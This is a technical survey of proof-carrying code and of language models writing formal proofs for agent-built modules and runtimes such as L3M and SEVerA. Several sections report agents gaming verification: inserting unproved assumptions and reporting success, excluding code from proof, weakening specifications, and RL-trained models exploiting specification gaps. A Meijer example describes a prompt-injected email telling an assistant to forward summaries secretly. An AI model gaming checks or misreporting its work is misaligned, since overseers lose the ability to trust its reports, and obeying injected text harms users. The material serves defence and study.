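1. The host publishes a safety policy. This contains a procedure for turning code into a logical formula, the rules of inference that a proof may use, and a precondition stating what the host guarantees whenever it calls the code.
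2. The author writes the program, applies the published procedure to obtain the formula, and finds a proof of it.
3. The author sends the code and the proof together.
4. The host computes the formula again from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes exactly this formula.
5. If the proof is valid, the host loads the code and runs it without additional safety checks.

The formula is one verification condition or several joined together. If it is true, no run of the program breaks the policy. Necula and Lee use an imaginary processor to define a safe run. It behaves like the real one but halts before any forbidden memory access. A proof shows that the program would never cause such a halt, so it can run on a real processor that makes no such checks.

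In a small example, a kernel keeps a table with one entry for each process. Each entry is a tag followed by a data word. A process may install code that reads both parts of its own entry, but the code may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. If the tag is at address a, the data word is at a + 8. The precondition is that both addresses are readable and that a + 8 is writable if the tag is not zero.

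The program reads the data and the tag, adds one to the data, and writes the result back unless the tag is zero. The generator works backwards from the end of the program. The write produces the condition "a + 8 is writable". The test before it weakens this to "if the tag is not zero, a + 8 is writable". The two reads add "a is readable" and "a + 8 is readable". The complete verification condition is that the precondition implies all of these, and here each follows almost directly. Without the test, a + 8 would have to be writable in every case. The precondition doesn't guarantee that, so no valid proof would exist.

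Because the host recomputes the formula, an attacker who alters the package in transit can't get code that violates the policy past the check. Changing the code usually changes the formula, so the old proof no longer fits, and changing the proof usually makes it invalid. If someone alters both and the check still succeeds, the new code also obeys the policy, though it may do something different from the original. A host that must run a specific program therefore also needs a signature or a hash.

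Necula and Lee's proofs are about machine code, so the loader does not have to trust the compiler. Many other systems prove properties of source code and then have to trust the compiler's translation. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, a blog post by a former doctoral student of Necula, distinguishes two remedies. A certified compiler has been proved to always translate correctly, while a certifying compiler produces a proof for each program it translates. The post also recommends proof-carrying code for AI agents that trade skills with strangers, since the buyer would not have to trust the seller.

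### Why checking is cheaper than finding

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which applies one rule from a fixed set. A program checks the proof by comparing each step with the rule it cites. Finding a proof is harder because it requires choosing the steps. If ten rules apply at every point and the proof has 20 steps, a blind search may have to consider 10²⁰ sequences, while the checker looks at 20 steps. Real theorem provers search much more efficiently, but they aren't guaranteed to find a proof.

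*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* points out that the author also has an advantage over the host, because whoever wrote the code usually understands best why it works. A host that analysed the code from scratch would not use that knowledge. In Necula and Lee's framework, the author can also change the program to make it easier to prove, for example by adding a run-time test where a fact is hard to establish. The test makes the program slightly slower, but the proof no longer depends on that fact.

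The checker can be small. Necula and Lee encoded their proofs so that checking a proof amounts to checking types, and their implementation took about five pages of C. That is easier to trust than a full theorem prover, although the host must also trust the generator of verification conditions and the rules in the policy. Even simple arithmetic rules must account for how the processor works. Sums on a 64-bit processor wrap around at 2⁶⁴, so Necula and Lee's rule that adding 8 to a number and then subtracting 8 gives back the original applies only if the original number fits in a register.

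In the worst case, however, the length of a proof grows exponentially with the size of the program, particularly when the code contains long runs of conditional branches. Necula and Lee hadn't run into this problem in their own examples, which were short.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, but write only to the scratch area. All branches had to go forward, which ruled out loops and guaranteed that every filter would stop. They wrote four filters in assembly language for a 175 MHz processor. IP, ARP and TCP in the table are network protocols.

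| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, at least 2,000 times as long as checking it. Necula and Lee described their theorem prover as a toy. When it could not complete a proof, a person had to add a new fact about arithmetic, but by the end it handled most practical filters without help.

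The filters then ran on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy university network. They were about ten times faster than equivalent filters for the BSD Packet Filter, the predecessor of eBPF, which at that time interpreted each instruction and checked it as it ran. They were also about 25 per cent faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts checks around memory accesses. The proof has to be checked only once. For filter 4, the time saved made up for the time spent checking after 1,200 packets compared with the BSD Packet Filter, and after 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. At the network's average of about 1,000 packets a second, that is roughly one second and half a minute.

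These results show that the method can be fast, but the task suited it well. The filters were short and had no loops, and the policy didn't require a filter to accept the right packets, so one that let everything through would have passed the check.

Necula and Lee also tried one program with a loop, a routine of 39 instructions that computes a checksum. Checking its proof took 3.6 milliseconds, and the routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's standard version. But the prover couldn't find the loop invariant, so they wrote it by hand. They considered finding loop invariants the main obstacle to automating proofs.

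Linux researchers have since combined the two approaches in BCF, a system described in *Keel*. When the eBPF verifier's ranges are too loose, it pauses and requests a proof from a solver outside the kernel. For `buffer[x + y]`, the solver would assume that x + (63 − x) exceeds 63 and derive a contradiction, and the kernel would check the derivation. The kernel doesn't need to trust the solver, but its proof checker must be correct, and *Keel* reports 13 previously unknown bugs in that checker.

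### The deletion limit by hand

The original log module has a loop, so its proof needs an invariant. Let n be the number of files deleted so far. This version of the loop behaves like the original:

```
n = 0
while files remain and n < 100:
    take the next file
    if it is an old log:
        delete it
        n = n + 1
```

Take "n ≤ 100" as the invariant. The generator then produces four verification conditions:

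- Before the first round, n is 0, so it needs 0 ≤ 100.
- In a round that deletes a file, it needs n < 100 ⇒ n + 1 ≤ 100.
- In a round that skips a file, n doesn't change, so it needs n ≤ 100 ⇒ n ≤ 100.
- When the loop ends, the invariant must imply the limit in the specification, so it again needs n ≤ 100 ⇒ n ≤ 100.

The generator works backwards to get the condition for a deleting round. The invariant must hold after `n = n + 1`, so n + 1 ≤ 100 must hold before it. The loop's guard guarantees that n < 100 at that point, and since n is a whole number, n + 1 is at most 100. The other three conditions are obvious. A complete proof would also show that n counts the deletions, which holds because the module adds one to n each time it deletes a file.

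Together these conditions cover directories of every size, including ones with millions of old logs, because they never mention the size.

Suppose the agent changes the module's guard to n ≤ 100. The condition for a deleting round becomes n ≤ 100 ⇒ n + 1 ≤ 100. At n = 100 the left side is true but the right side becomes 101 ≤ 100, so the condition is false. The changed module can delete 101 files, and the host will reject it whatever proof accompanies it.

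The agent might try a weaker invariant, n ≤ 101. The deleting round now passes, because n ≤ 100 implies n + 1 ≤ 101. But at the end of the loop, the host must check that n ≤ 101 implies n ≤ 100, which is false at n = 101. A bad invariant may make a correct module fail, but it can't get a faulty one accepted, so the host can let the agent choose any invariant.

A correct module can fail the check if its invariant is too weak. Suppose the agent offers only "n is a whole number" as the invariant for the original loop. That does not rule out n = 150 when the loop ends, so the last verification condition fails, even though n never reaches 150 when the module runs. A failed condition is therefore not always evidence of a fault in the code, and the author has to find out whether the counterexample can actually occur.

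The version that deletes in batches of 64 can delete more than 100 logs. The condition for a full batch is n < 100 ⇒ n + 64 ≤ 100, where n is the number of logs already deleted. This is false for every n from 37 to 99, including 64, the count after the first batch. The agent can repair the module by limiting each batch to the smaller of 64 and 100 − n. The total then never exceeds 100, so the condition holds. Given 200 old logs, the repaired module deletes 64 and then 36, and it is still much faster than the original.

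### Language models as authors of the proof

A language model might take over the author's share of the work, which is the most laborious part. In *Vision Paper*, Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024) describe an early prototype of this method, which they call proof-carrying code completions. They built it with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier generates conditions much like those above and passes them to an automatic solver.

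The user picks a safety property from a list, such as "no file path contains `..`", instead of writing a specification. The system attaches matching preconditions to every dangerous file operation, and Dafny rejects any program that calls one of these operations without establishing its preconditions. If verification fails, the model receives the error messages and can try again, up to five attempts in total. The method assumes that generated code can reach the file system only through these operations.

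The case study was a function that appends a file name to the path `/home/user/documents/`. Without the system, GPT-4 wrote a short Python function that joins the two pieces of text. Given the name `../../etc/passwd`, this function produces a path that leads out of the directory. With the system, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny version that passed on the first attempt. It used about 3,350 tokens, which cost roughly 11 US cents.

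GPT-4 put the preconditions on its own function, so that nobody may call it with a file name containing a dangerous pattern. This is legitimate, but it makes the caller responsible for meeting the preconditions, and a caller that gets the name from a user or a model still has to test it first. A function's preconditions can also contradict each other, in which case no call can satisfy them and Dafny will accept anything in the function's body. Kamran and colleagues checked for such contradictions by inserting a statement that is always false and seeing whether Dafny would accept it.

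The experiment is thin evidence. The paper reports a single task, for which the safety properties were translated into preconditions by hand. It also reports that getting working Dafny from the model was far harder than getting working code in a mainstream language. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so we can infer little from the experiment about how well current ones write proofs. Unlike in Necula and Lee's scheme, the user's machine runs Dafny's verifier and solver on the annotated program, so the user has to trust more software than a five-page proof checker.

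### Checking an agent's plan

In 2025, Meijer proposed applying the same idea to an agent's planned actions as well as to the code it keeps. His example is an email assistant with one tool for fetching messages and another for sending them. One message in the inbox contains instructions to forward a summary of all the others to an outside address and to keep quiet about it. An ordinary agent reads the messages before deciding what to do, so text in a message can steer its next action.

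In Meijer's design, the model writes the whole plan before it reads any message. The plan is a short program in a restricted format. It fetches the messages and names the result `emails_fetched`, summarises them and names the result `email_summary`, then returns the summary. The names stand for data that the model hasn't seen. The plan is already fixed when the malicious message arrives, so the message can't add a step to it.

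An attacker could still tamper with something the model reads while planning, such as a tool description. The plan might then include a step that sends the summary to the attacker. The harness therefore verifies the plan before running any of it, and rejects it if fetched messages can flow to an outside address. The plan is much easier to analyse than a general program because it has few steps and can act only through known tools.

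Meijer describes agents that prove their plans safe, but in his examples the host's own analysis tools do the reasoning. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, stay closer to Necula and Lee by having an AI system return a machine-checkable proof with each answer. In one case study, a tax computation, the proof shows that the result follows from the inputs under published rules. They exclude free-form prose and treat the truth of the inputs and the correctness of the rules as separate problems.

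Meijer's article reports no experiment, and he acknowledges that nobody has formally measured how planning in advance affects an agent's usefulness. A language model also summarises the messages, and malicious text in them could lead it to produce a misleading summary. Meijer leaves that problem to conventional filters. Many tasks can't be fully planned in advance because the next step depends on a message's contents. The agent then has to plan again after reading the message, and an attacker's text can influence the new plan. Verification will stop the new plan only if the plan breaks a written rule.

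## How well AI systems write the proofs

The file-path experiment by Kamran and colleagues covered a single task. Researchers have since tested models on thousands of tasks, and the results depend heavily on whether the model has to prove existing code correct, write both code and proof for a given specification, or write the specification as well. Current models can often write code and proofs for small programs, but there is much less evidence that they can write a specification that captures what the user wants.

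### The vericoding benchmark

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines "vericoding" as generating verified code from a formal specification. Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus (which adds specifications and proofs to Rust programs) and Lean (a proof assistant and programming language). The tasks came from existing verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries. They removed any existing code and proofs, leaving gaps for the model to fill. Where a source had only an informal description, they produced a formal specification, and they used language models to translate specifications between the three languages. After quality checks, 10,868 tasks remained.

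Each model was given a specification and returned code with a proof. If the checker rejected the answer, the model was given the error messages and could try again, with up to five attempts in total for most tasks. A script also rejected answers that used known tricks for bypassing the checker.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
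| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Dafny is easier partly because its automatic solver, an SMT solver, finds most of the proofs, so the model mainly writes annotations. For the log module's limit of 100 deletions, it would write only the loop invariant. In Lean, the model must also write the proof, usually as a series of tactics, which are commands that solve a goal or break it into simpler ones. One tactic may be enough for each condition in that simple loop, but the model has to choose the right one.

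Verus also relies on an SMT solver, so the solver can't be the whole explanation. Bursuc and colleagues point out that Verus proofs must deal with the fixed-size integers of real Rust programs, which can overflow, while Dafny's numbers behave like mathematical ones. Verus is also newer, so models have seen less of it. They suspect that the models' training in Lean was mainly on mathematics. A person writing Lean also sees the remaining goals after every step, whereas the models got feedback only five times per task.

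Most tasks could be solved in under 100 lines, and longer solutions failed more often. A success means less when the specification doesn't quite match the intended task. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful answers for each language and source, and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations.

### Newer results in Lean

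The 2025 rates are now well out of date. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks, including all 189 from Verina, a benchmark of small programming problems. Using the original procedure, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 per cent. GPT-5 had solved 22.5 per cent of the same tasks in 2025, so the newer model alone made little difference.

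Yao then turned on reasoning, kept the whole conversation between attempts, and let the model search Lean's main library of proved results. GPT-5.4 solved 60.3 per cent of tasks with ten calls to the model per task, at about 15 US cents a task. It solved 95.0 per cent with fifty calls. On Verina alone, it reached 96.3 per cent.

The extra calls mattered most for the hardest tasks, 62 problems about arithmetic on very large numbers. GPT-5.4 solved 20 of them after twenty calls, 42 after thirty and 54 after fifty. A weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 38.1 per cent of the 423 tasks, also with fifty calls. Yao considers the benchmark effectively saturated. However, Yao left out the groups of tasks with less reliable specifications, so the 95 per cent is not directly comparable with the 26.8 per cent in the table.

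Other results on Verina are much lower. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write code and then gave each up to fifty attempts to prove it. For the two models, 15 and 19 per cent of the outputs ended with a proof of correctness. More than half of the outputs passed their tests, but the models could neither prove them correct nor find a counterexample. Each reply was limited to 4,096 tokens, and the models could not change the code to make it easier to prove once the proof attempts began. *P$^{3}$* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 with Lean tools scored 68.8 per cent on Verina, and 74.6 per cent when the agent planned the program and the proof together. A low score may therefore depend as much on the set-up as on the model.

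Larger programs are still difficult. *Vero* (2026) tests agents on writing both code and proofs for 43 multi-module Lean projects. The strongest configuration completed 27, and ten were not completed by any configuration. The best agent met over 80 per cent of the individual specifications, but often failed to find invariants that several parts of a project needed, or to keep the whole project consistent. The benchmark has no concurrent protocols, because they were hard to translate into Lean projects of moderate size.

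### Proving code that already exists

Models do well at proving Dafny code that someone else has already written. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs with their proof annotations removed, the best result rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025, according to Bursuc and colleagues. Together, the models they tested solved 96 per cent of the programs.

Results in Verus on harder programs are very different. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes a benchmark of 946 competitive programming problems. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from a description for 92.18 per cent of them, but when given the specification and finished code, it produced an acceptable proof for only 13.95 per cent. These are the baseline results published with the benchmark, and Yao's experiment suggests that a more persistent agent might do much better. But the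 code is fixed, so the model can't simplify it to make the proof easier, as an agent rewriting its own module usually can.

*Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoRocq, an agent that writes proofs for Coq, a proof assistant now officially named Rocq. AutoRocq can query Coq for relevant facts before choosing its next step. It proved 30.9 per cent of a set of logical conditions taken from C programs. In a case study on memory management code from the Linux kernel, it proved 12 lemmas (intermediate results), while earlier systems proved 2 to 10.

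Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, got far better results with a simpler method. Their system, Aria, gives a lemma to Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 and lets the model choose its strategy. When the model submits a proof, Coq's kernel, a small proof-checking program, makes the final decision on whether it is valid. If the proof fails, Aria returns the failing line, the error message and the goal still to be proved. The model can revise its proof up to thirty times.

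The main test used Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. An Iris lemma can take an expert hours or days to prove. Kan and colleagues removed the existing proofs from Iris's four core modules, kept the statements, and cut their agent, Aria, off from the internet and the project's version history. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79 per cent of them on the first attempt. The hardest lemma in the library needed 28 retries, and the full run took about 380 hours of model time. Aria also proved all 217 lemmas about parts of Rust's standard library, and all 318 in a library on regular languages, where earlier systems had proved about one in eight.

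Iris is public, so the model may well have seen its proofs in training. Kan and colleagues report that, apart from trivial cases, Aria's proofs differed from the originals. They also tested Aria on 72 lemmas that had no Lean proofs, taken from an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean, and it proved all of them. This is good evidence against simple copying, though the model could have learned from proofs of the corresponding Coq results.

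A more important limitation for self-modifying agents is that every lemma in the main test already had a human proof. Experts had found true statements and divided the theory into manageable pieces. An agent that has just rewritten its log module has no assurance that its lemmas are true or manageable, so thirty failed attempts could mean either that the proof is difficult or that the module is faulty.

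### An agent-written security collection

Philipp's project is closer to ordinary engineering because the coding agents had to build software from published standards and write the specifications themselves. The collection contains 77,700 lines of Ada and SPARK. SPARK's checker, GNATprove, established all 49,280 proof obligations, a few of them with help from an interactive proof assistant. Philipp used GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, and noticed no change in quality after the switch. The agents worked from an instruction file about writing provable code, which they updated after each project. The human supervisor gave high-level direction and reviewed the results, but wrote no code or proofs.

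| Part | Lines of code | Proof obligations | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | 34,820 | Functional correctness for the SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash families, AES encryption and X25519 key exchange; for the rest, mainly absence of run-time errors |
| Certificate authority | 17,300 | 2,696 | Functional correctness for parsing; otherwise absence of run-time errors |
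| TLS 1.3 and Matrix messaging client | 15,000 | 3,496 | Absence of run-time errors |
| IKEv2 (sets up private network connections) | 6,700 | 2,039 | Absence of run-time errors |
| SSH transport | 3,800 | 1,190 | Absence of run-time errors |
| Hash map (human-written) | 1,800 | 5,039 | Functional correctness |

The three pieces of protocol software make up about a third of the code and have only the weaker kind of proof. Nearly all the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers also has only the weaker kind, and tests found defects that remained after the proofs were done.

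Philipp estimates that the method needed 20 to 40 times less human time than comparable verification by hand, based on a single comparison that he calls illustrative only. A junior SPARK developer took about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a version of FrodoKEM, a quantum-resistant method for agreeing on a secret key, and prove it free of run-time errors. Supervising the agents took about six hours, which gives the factor of 40. Including the time spent on review and on building the instruction file reduces the factor to about 20. A more experienced developer might have needed less than six weeks, and neither version had a proof of functional correctness. FrodoKEM, a second key method called ML-KEM and the SSH prototype together took only about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in model fees.

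### How agents get around the checker

While working on ML-KEM, the agent couldn't prove some of the obligations. It inserted `pragma Assume`, an instruction that makes GNATprove accept a condition without proof, and reported success. The same trick would work on the log module that deletes files in batches of 64:

```
assume deleted + 64 <= 100
delete the next 64 files
deleted = deleted + 64
```

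With the assumption, the checker can prove that the total never exceeds 100. But the assumption is false after the first batch, and the module goes on to delete 128 files.

A human reviewer noticed the assumptions, and Philipp added a rule against using them this way to the agents' instructions. The agent then excluded code from proof in many places with the setting `SPARK_Mode => Off`. GNATprove doesn't examine the body of an excluded procedure, but it relies on the procedure's contract (its specification) when checking code that calls the procedure. In the log module, the agent could move the whole deletion loop into an excluded procedure whose contract specifies at most 100 deletions, and all the code that GNATprove checked would pass.

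An agent that can edit the specification can simply weaken it. If the agent raises the specification's limit from 100 to 200 files, it can write a valid proof, because the batching module never deletes more than 128. Kan and colleagues describe the same problem in Coq, where an agent with free access to a proof file can drop or weaken the lemma it was supposed to prove, and the kernel will still accept the file.

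### Defences against evasion

The simplest defence is to forbid unproved assumptions. Aria blocks any edit that adds `Admitted`, which leaves a Coq proof unfinished, or an `Axiom`, which declares a statement true without proof. Yao's harness rejects the Lean equivalents, as well as unsafe type conversions and code whose implementation is written in another language. A text search catches only the tricks on its list, so it also helps to check which axioms the finished proof depends on. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that its agent, using Claude Opus 5 at a high effort setting, solved 100 tasks under the benchmark's own rules, but only 96 when proofs that used disallowed axioms did not count. At low effort, it solved 89 under the stricter rule. The theorems whose proofs were excluded may still be true.

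The harness should also compare the theorem the agent proved with the one it was asked to prove. Aria checks after each turn that no target lemma has disappeared or changed. The comparison has to cover definitions too, because an agent could leave the theorem "every deleted file is an old log" unchanged but redefine "old log" to include every file.

Finalizing the specification before the agent starts and keeping it where the agent can't edit it is safer still. In Yao's harness, the model returns only the pieces that fill the gaps, and the harness inserts them into a fresh copy of the original specification each time. When an agent is rewriting a module that already works, the old code can serve as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents write a faster version of a Lean function and prove that it always gives the same result as the original.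 They produced 156 verified improvements for 189 functions from Verina. The batching module would fail this test, because for 200 old logs it returns 128 instead of 100. But code proved equivalent to the old version also keeps any mistakes in it. The log module also acts on a disk, so someone would first have to describe its effects on files in Lean.

Some evasions still need a human reviewer. Philipp could not ban `SPARK_Mode => Off`, because code that handles network connections legitimately needs it, so the project relied on instructions to the agents and on review. A harness could keep a list of approved exclusions and stop whenever an agent adds a new one, but a person would still have to decide whether it is justified and whether its contract is true.

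Keeping a specification fixed doesn't help if it was too weak to begin with. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models on Dafny tasks and rewarded them when the verifier accepted their programs. The measured success rate rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but the models were exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let models learn from several rounds of feedback, the rate on the cleaned-up benchmark rose from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent. An agent that keeps whichever module passes the checker could also end up exploiting such gaps.

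A specification can also omit a requirement because it seemed too obvious to state. *P$^{3}$* notes that agents sometimes satisfy Verina's specifications with exponential-time programs, since the specifications don't require them to be fast. Other specifications contain so much of the algorithm that a model can copy the answer from them. *WybeCoder* (2026) tries to reduce such copying by asking for imperative code, written as a sequence of steps that change stored values, and using a language model to judge whether the answer is imperative.

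### Writing the specification

There is little evidence about this task because most benchmarks supply the specification and test only the steps after it, as *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) points out. CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems, is an exception that covers the whole process. According to Amrollahi and colleagues, it also requires the model's specification to match a reference specification. That works in a benchmark, but an agent whose user already had a correct reference wouldn't need to write a specification.

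The vericoding benchmark suggests that writing formal specifications is hard for models. Bursuc and colleagues judged about 15 per cent of the translations they inspected to be poor, even though the models usually had a formal specification to start from, which should be easier than starting from a user's wishes. They inspected only tasks that a model then solved, so the share among all translations could be higher or lower.

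People also find it hard to write specifications. Tan mentions a project to formalise a result in advanced mathematics in which a team of experts took a month just to state the key theorem in Lean. Kan and colleagues leave generating specifications to future work. In Philipp's project, the agents wrote specifications, and the reviewer could compare them with published standards. The log module has no published standard, so a reviewer would have to ask the people who use the logs what the module should keep.

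## Agent runtimes that check modules before loading them

Few users will write a specification for every small tool that an agent makes, and an agent that writes its own specification can weaken it. L3M, Amazon's agent runtime, avoids this problem by checking only what a new tool can access, not whether it does its job. SEVerA proves that an agent's program meets a specification. VeriGuard verifies a rule and then uses it to screen the agent's actions, and Agent libOS relies mainly on checks made while a tool runs.

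### L3M: a type as a permission request

L3M is written in Lean, and agents extend it in the same language. For example, an agent that repeatedly searches a project for TODO comments can write the search once as a Lean program and save it on its own branch. The next time the agent starts, the harness checks the program and, if it passes, offers it to the model as a tool. The search then runs as ordinary code, without a model call for every file.

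Every expression in Lean has a type, such as "whole number" or "function from text to text", and Lean rejects a program whose types don't fit together. L3M uses types to control what a tool can do. The harness gives a tool a set of operations, grouped into effect classes such as reading files, writing files and fetching web pages, and the tool must declare which classes it uses. It can't give commands to the operating system directly. A program that tries to fetch a web page without declaring network access has no fetch operation to call, so Lean rejects it. Eisenach and colleagues describe the type as a permission request, because a person can learn the most a tool could do from its type, without reading the code.

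For the log module, the request would look roughly like this:

```
delete_old_logs
    effects:   read files, write files, read the clock
    receives:  the tokens that the agent already holds
```

To perform an operation, a tool needs capability tokens as well as the declared effect. The tokens carry the limits of each permission. The file token contains the directories the agent may change, and the network token contains the hosts it may contact. Only the part of L3M that defines a kind of token can create tokens of that kind. When an agent starts, the harness creates a token for each kind of access in the agent's grant, a record that a human or a parent agent writes and the agent itself can't edit. New tools receive these same tokens. If the grant includes no network access, no network token exists, and the harness doesn't offer the model any tool that declares network access. However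 many tools an agent writes, none of them should therefore reach anything the agent couldn't already reach.

L3M uses the type of a path to ensure that its file tools accept only paths inside the agent's own directories. The module `tidy`, which deletes the user's thesis if P halts, therefore could not request the deletion. The code that carries out each file operation checks the path again and does not follow symbolic links, which could otherwise lead from a permitted directory to a forbidden one.

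### The order of L3M's checks

Lean source can contain small programs that run while Lean is still working out what the source means, a stage known as elaboration. A harness that elaborated a malicious file and then rejected it would already have run the attacker's code, much like a harness that imports a Python module in order to inspect it. L3M therefore checks a new tool in this order:

1. **Shape.** Before elaboration, the harness expands any abbreviations in the source and checks that the file is a single expression, with no tactics, compiler options or local recursion.
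2. **Constants.** It then elaborates the expression using a restricted vocabulary, which contains nothing that creates a token or reaches the operating system directly. It rejects code marked as unsafe, functions that Lean hasn't shown to terminate, and functions implemented in another language. It also rejects any axiom beyond Lean's standard three, which rules out `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.
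3. **Type.** The expression must have the type of a tool program and may use only the effect classes it declares.
4. **Declared effects.** L3M must permit those classes in agent-written programs, and the agent must hold tokens that cover them.

Agent-written programs have no operation for calling a model, compiling code or running a shell command. They can start child agents, but only with grants no wider than the agent's own.

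The version of the log module that deletes 128 files would pass all these checks. It declares the same effects as the original, and the limit of 100 isn't part of its type. The checks don't confine it to `LOG_DIR` either, because the file token covers every directory the agent may write to. Its calls wouldn't need review, because by default L3M reviews a call only if the harness can't undo its effects and no token limits their reach. The harness can undo file changes inside the agent's directories, and the file token limits their reach.

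The harness saves a file's contents before changing it, so it should be able to restore the 28 logs that the module wrongly deleted, until Git's routine clean-up discards the saved copies.

### What the L3M developers proved

Because Lean also checks proofs, the developers could prove facts about the same code that runs. They proved that no accepted path climbs out of the agent's directories and that the harness creates tokens only for access that the grant gives. For agent-written tools, they proved that an accepted program's syntax contains no forbidden construct and that every constant it names directly is on the permitted list.

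No theorem covers the whole loading process. Eisenach and colleagues argue from the design that the checks together confine a malicious program, and they support this with tests. They say there is no proof that a malicious Lean file can't affect the machine while the harness is loading it. The argument also depends on Lean's elaborator, on the code that performs file and network operations, and on a build-time check that stops other parts of L3M from creating tokens.

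Some theorems rest on explicit assumptions about the outside world. For example, the theorem that the harness can restore an edited file assumes that Git returns the same bytes it stored. Writing claims formally can also expose mistakes. Even a direct child of an agent can exceed the grant recorded for that agent, because the child also gets access to the agent's own branches, which the grant doesn't list. The developers give a counterexample to the seemingly obvious claim that every descendant stays within the original agent's recorded grant, and prove a corrected version that includes those branches.

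The theorems have acknowledged limits. They restrict what a tool call can do, but none covers a whole session or shows that the model should have made the call or that a patch is correct. An agent that may read a secret key and push files to a shared repository can still copy the key into a file and push it. The most permissive kind of grant includes an unsandboxed shell, which the confinement argument doesn't cover.

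An agent may also work on L3M's own source code. If its change breaks a proved theorem, L3M no longer compiles, but the agent could weaken the theorem in the same edit. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the specification and the evaluation criteria under a separate grant.

### What the restrictions cost

The developers used Terminal-Bench to measure how much work agents could still do. The benchmark gives an agent a container and an instruction, then runs tests on the result. The developers used 37 tasks, with three attempts at each. All configurations ran Claude Opus 5, and Claude Code ran with its permission checks turned off.

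| Configuration | Tasks solved within three attempts | Million tokens per passing attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 59.5% | 4.43 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 7.70 |
| L3M without a shell, with agent-written tools | 27.0% | 7.74 |
| L3M without a shell or agent-written tools | 24.3% | 6.17 |

Eisenach and colleagues conclude that agents without a shell could do about two thirds of what agents with one could. But the number of successful attempts fell more steeply, from 34 to 18. Agent-written tools raised the success rate by 2.7 percentage points, which is one task out of 37, so the experiment doesn't establish that they help. The developers hadn't tuned the prompt to encourage their use, and they attribute the gap between L3M and Claude Code partly to a general lack of tuning.

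In a separate comparison, a second model reviewed every shell call. Agents needed 101 to 107 model calls per successful attempt with review and 53 without, and their success rate didn't change measurably. In about 6 per cent of the reviewed calls, the agent used a safer tool instead, and 2.4 per cent ended in a disagreement that a human would have had to settle.

These experiments measure usefulness and overhead. The developers correctly note that no experiment can add to a theorem, but confinement of a malicious tool is one of the properties they argue for without a complete proof. A benchmark of hostile Lean programs would have been useful evidence about confinement.

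### SEVerA: proofs that survive retraining

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) aims to verify that entire agent programs do their job, including programs that call language models, whereas L3M does not check whether a tool does its job. In SEVerA, a user supplies a precondition and a postcondition. A planner model then writes the agent in a subset of Dafny, and Dafny's verifier must accept the program before anyone uses it. Verification is difficult because the program's behaviour depends on models whose output nobody can predict, and the system may later train those models further.

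Their solution is to put a guard around every model call. Each call has its own contract, which the planner writes, and works as follows:

1. The program builds a prompt and calls the model.
2. Ordinary code tests the output against the contract.
3. If the output passes, the program uses it. Otherwise, the program tells the model which conditions failed and tries again, up to five times in all.
4. If every attempt fails, the program runs a fallback, a piece of code that calls no model and that Dafny has proved to satisfy the contract.

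Let θ stand for the model's parameters, or weights. Let g_θ(x) be the result of a guarded call on input x, Φ the contract's precondition and Ψ its postcondition. The guarantee is that

for every θ and every x, Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, g_θ(x)).

The proof considers two cases: either the output passed the test, which evaluates Ψ exactly, or it came from the fallback, which is separately proved to satisfy Ψ. Neither case depends on the model's parameters, so Dafny can verify the rest of the program using only the contracts, and later training can't invalidate that verification. The method requires contracts that ordinary code can evaluate on a single output, which rules out conditions such as "this formula is correct for every real number".

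In one experiment, the system had to find a formula from noisy data. The true formula was √(1.23x) for x ≥ 0, and the system's formula had to satisfy two known lower bounds, x^0.8 when x is at most 1 and √x when x is at least 1. The planner first tried y = ax + b, with guarded neural networks setting a and b between 0 and 1. Dafny rejected this because the networks could output a = b = 0, which gives y = 0 and violates both bounds.

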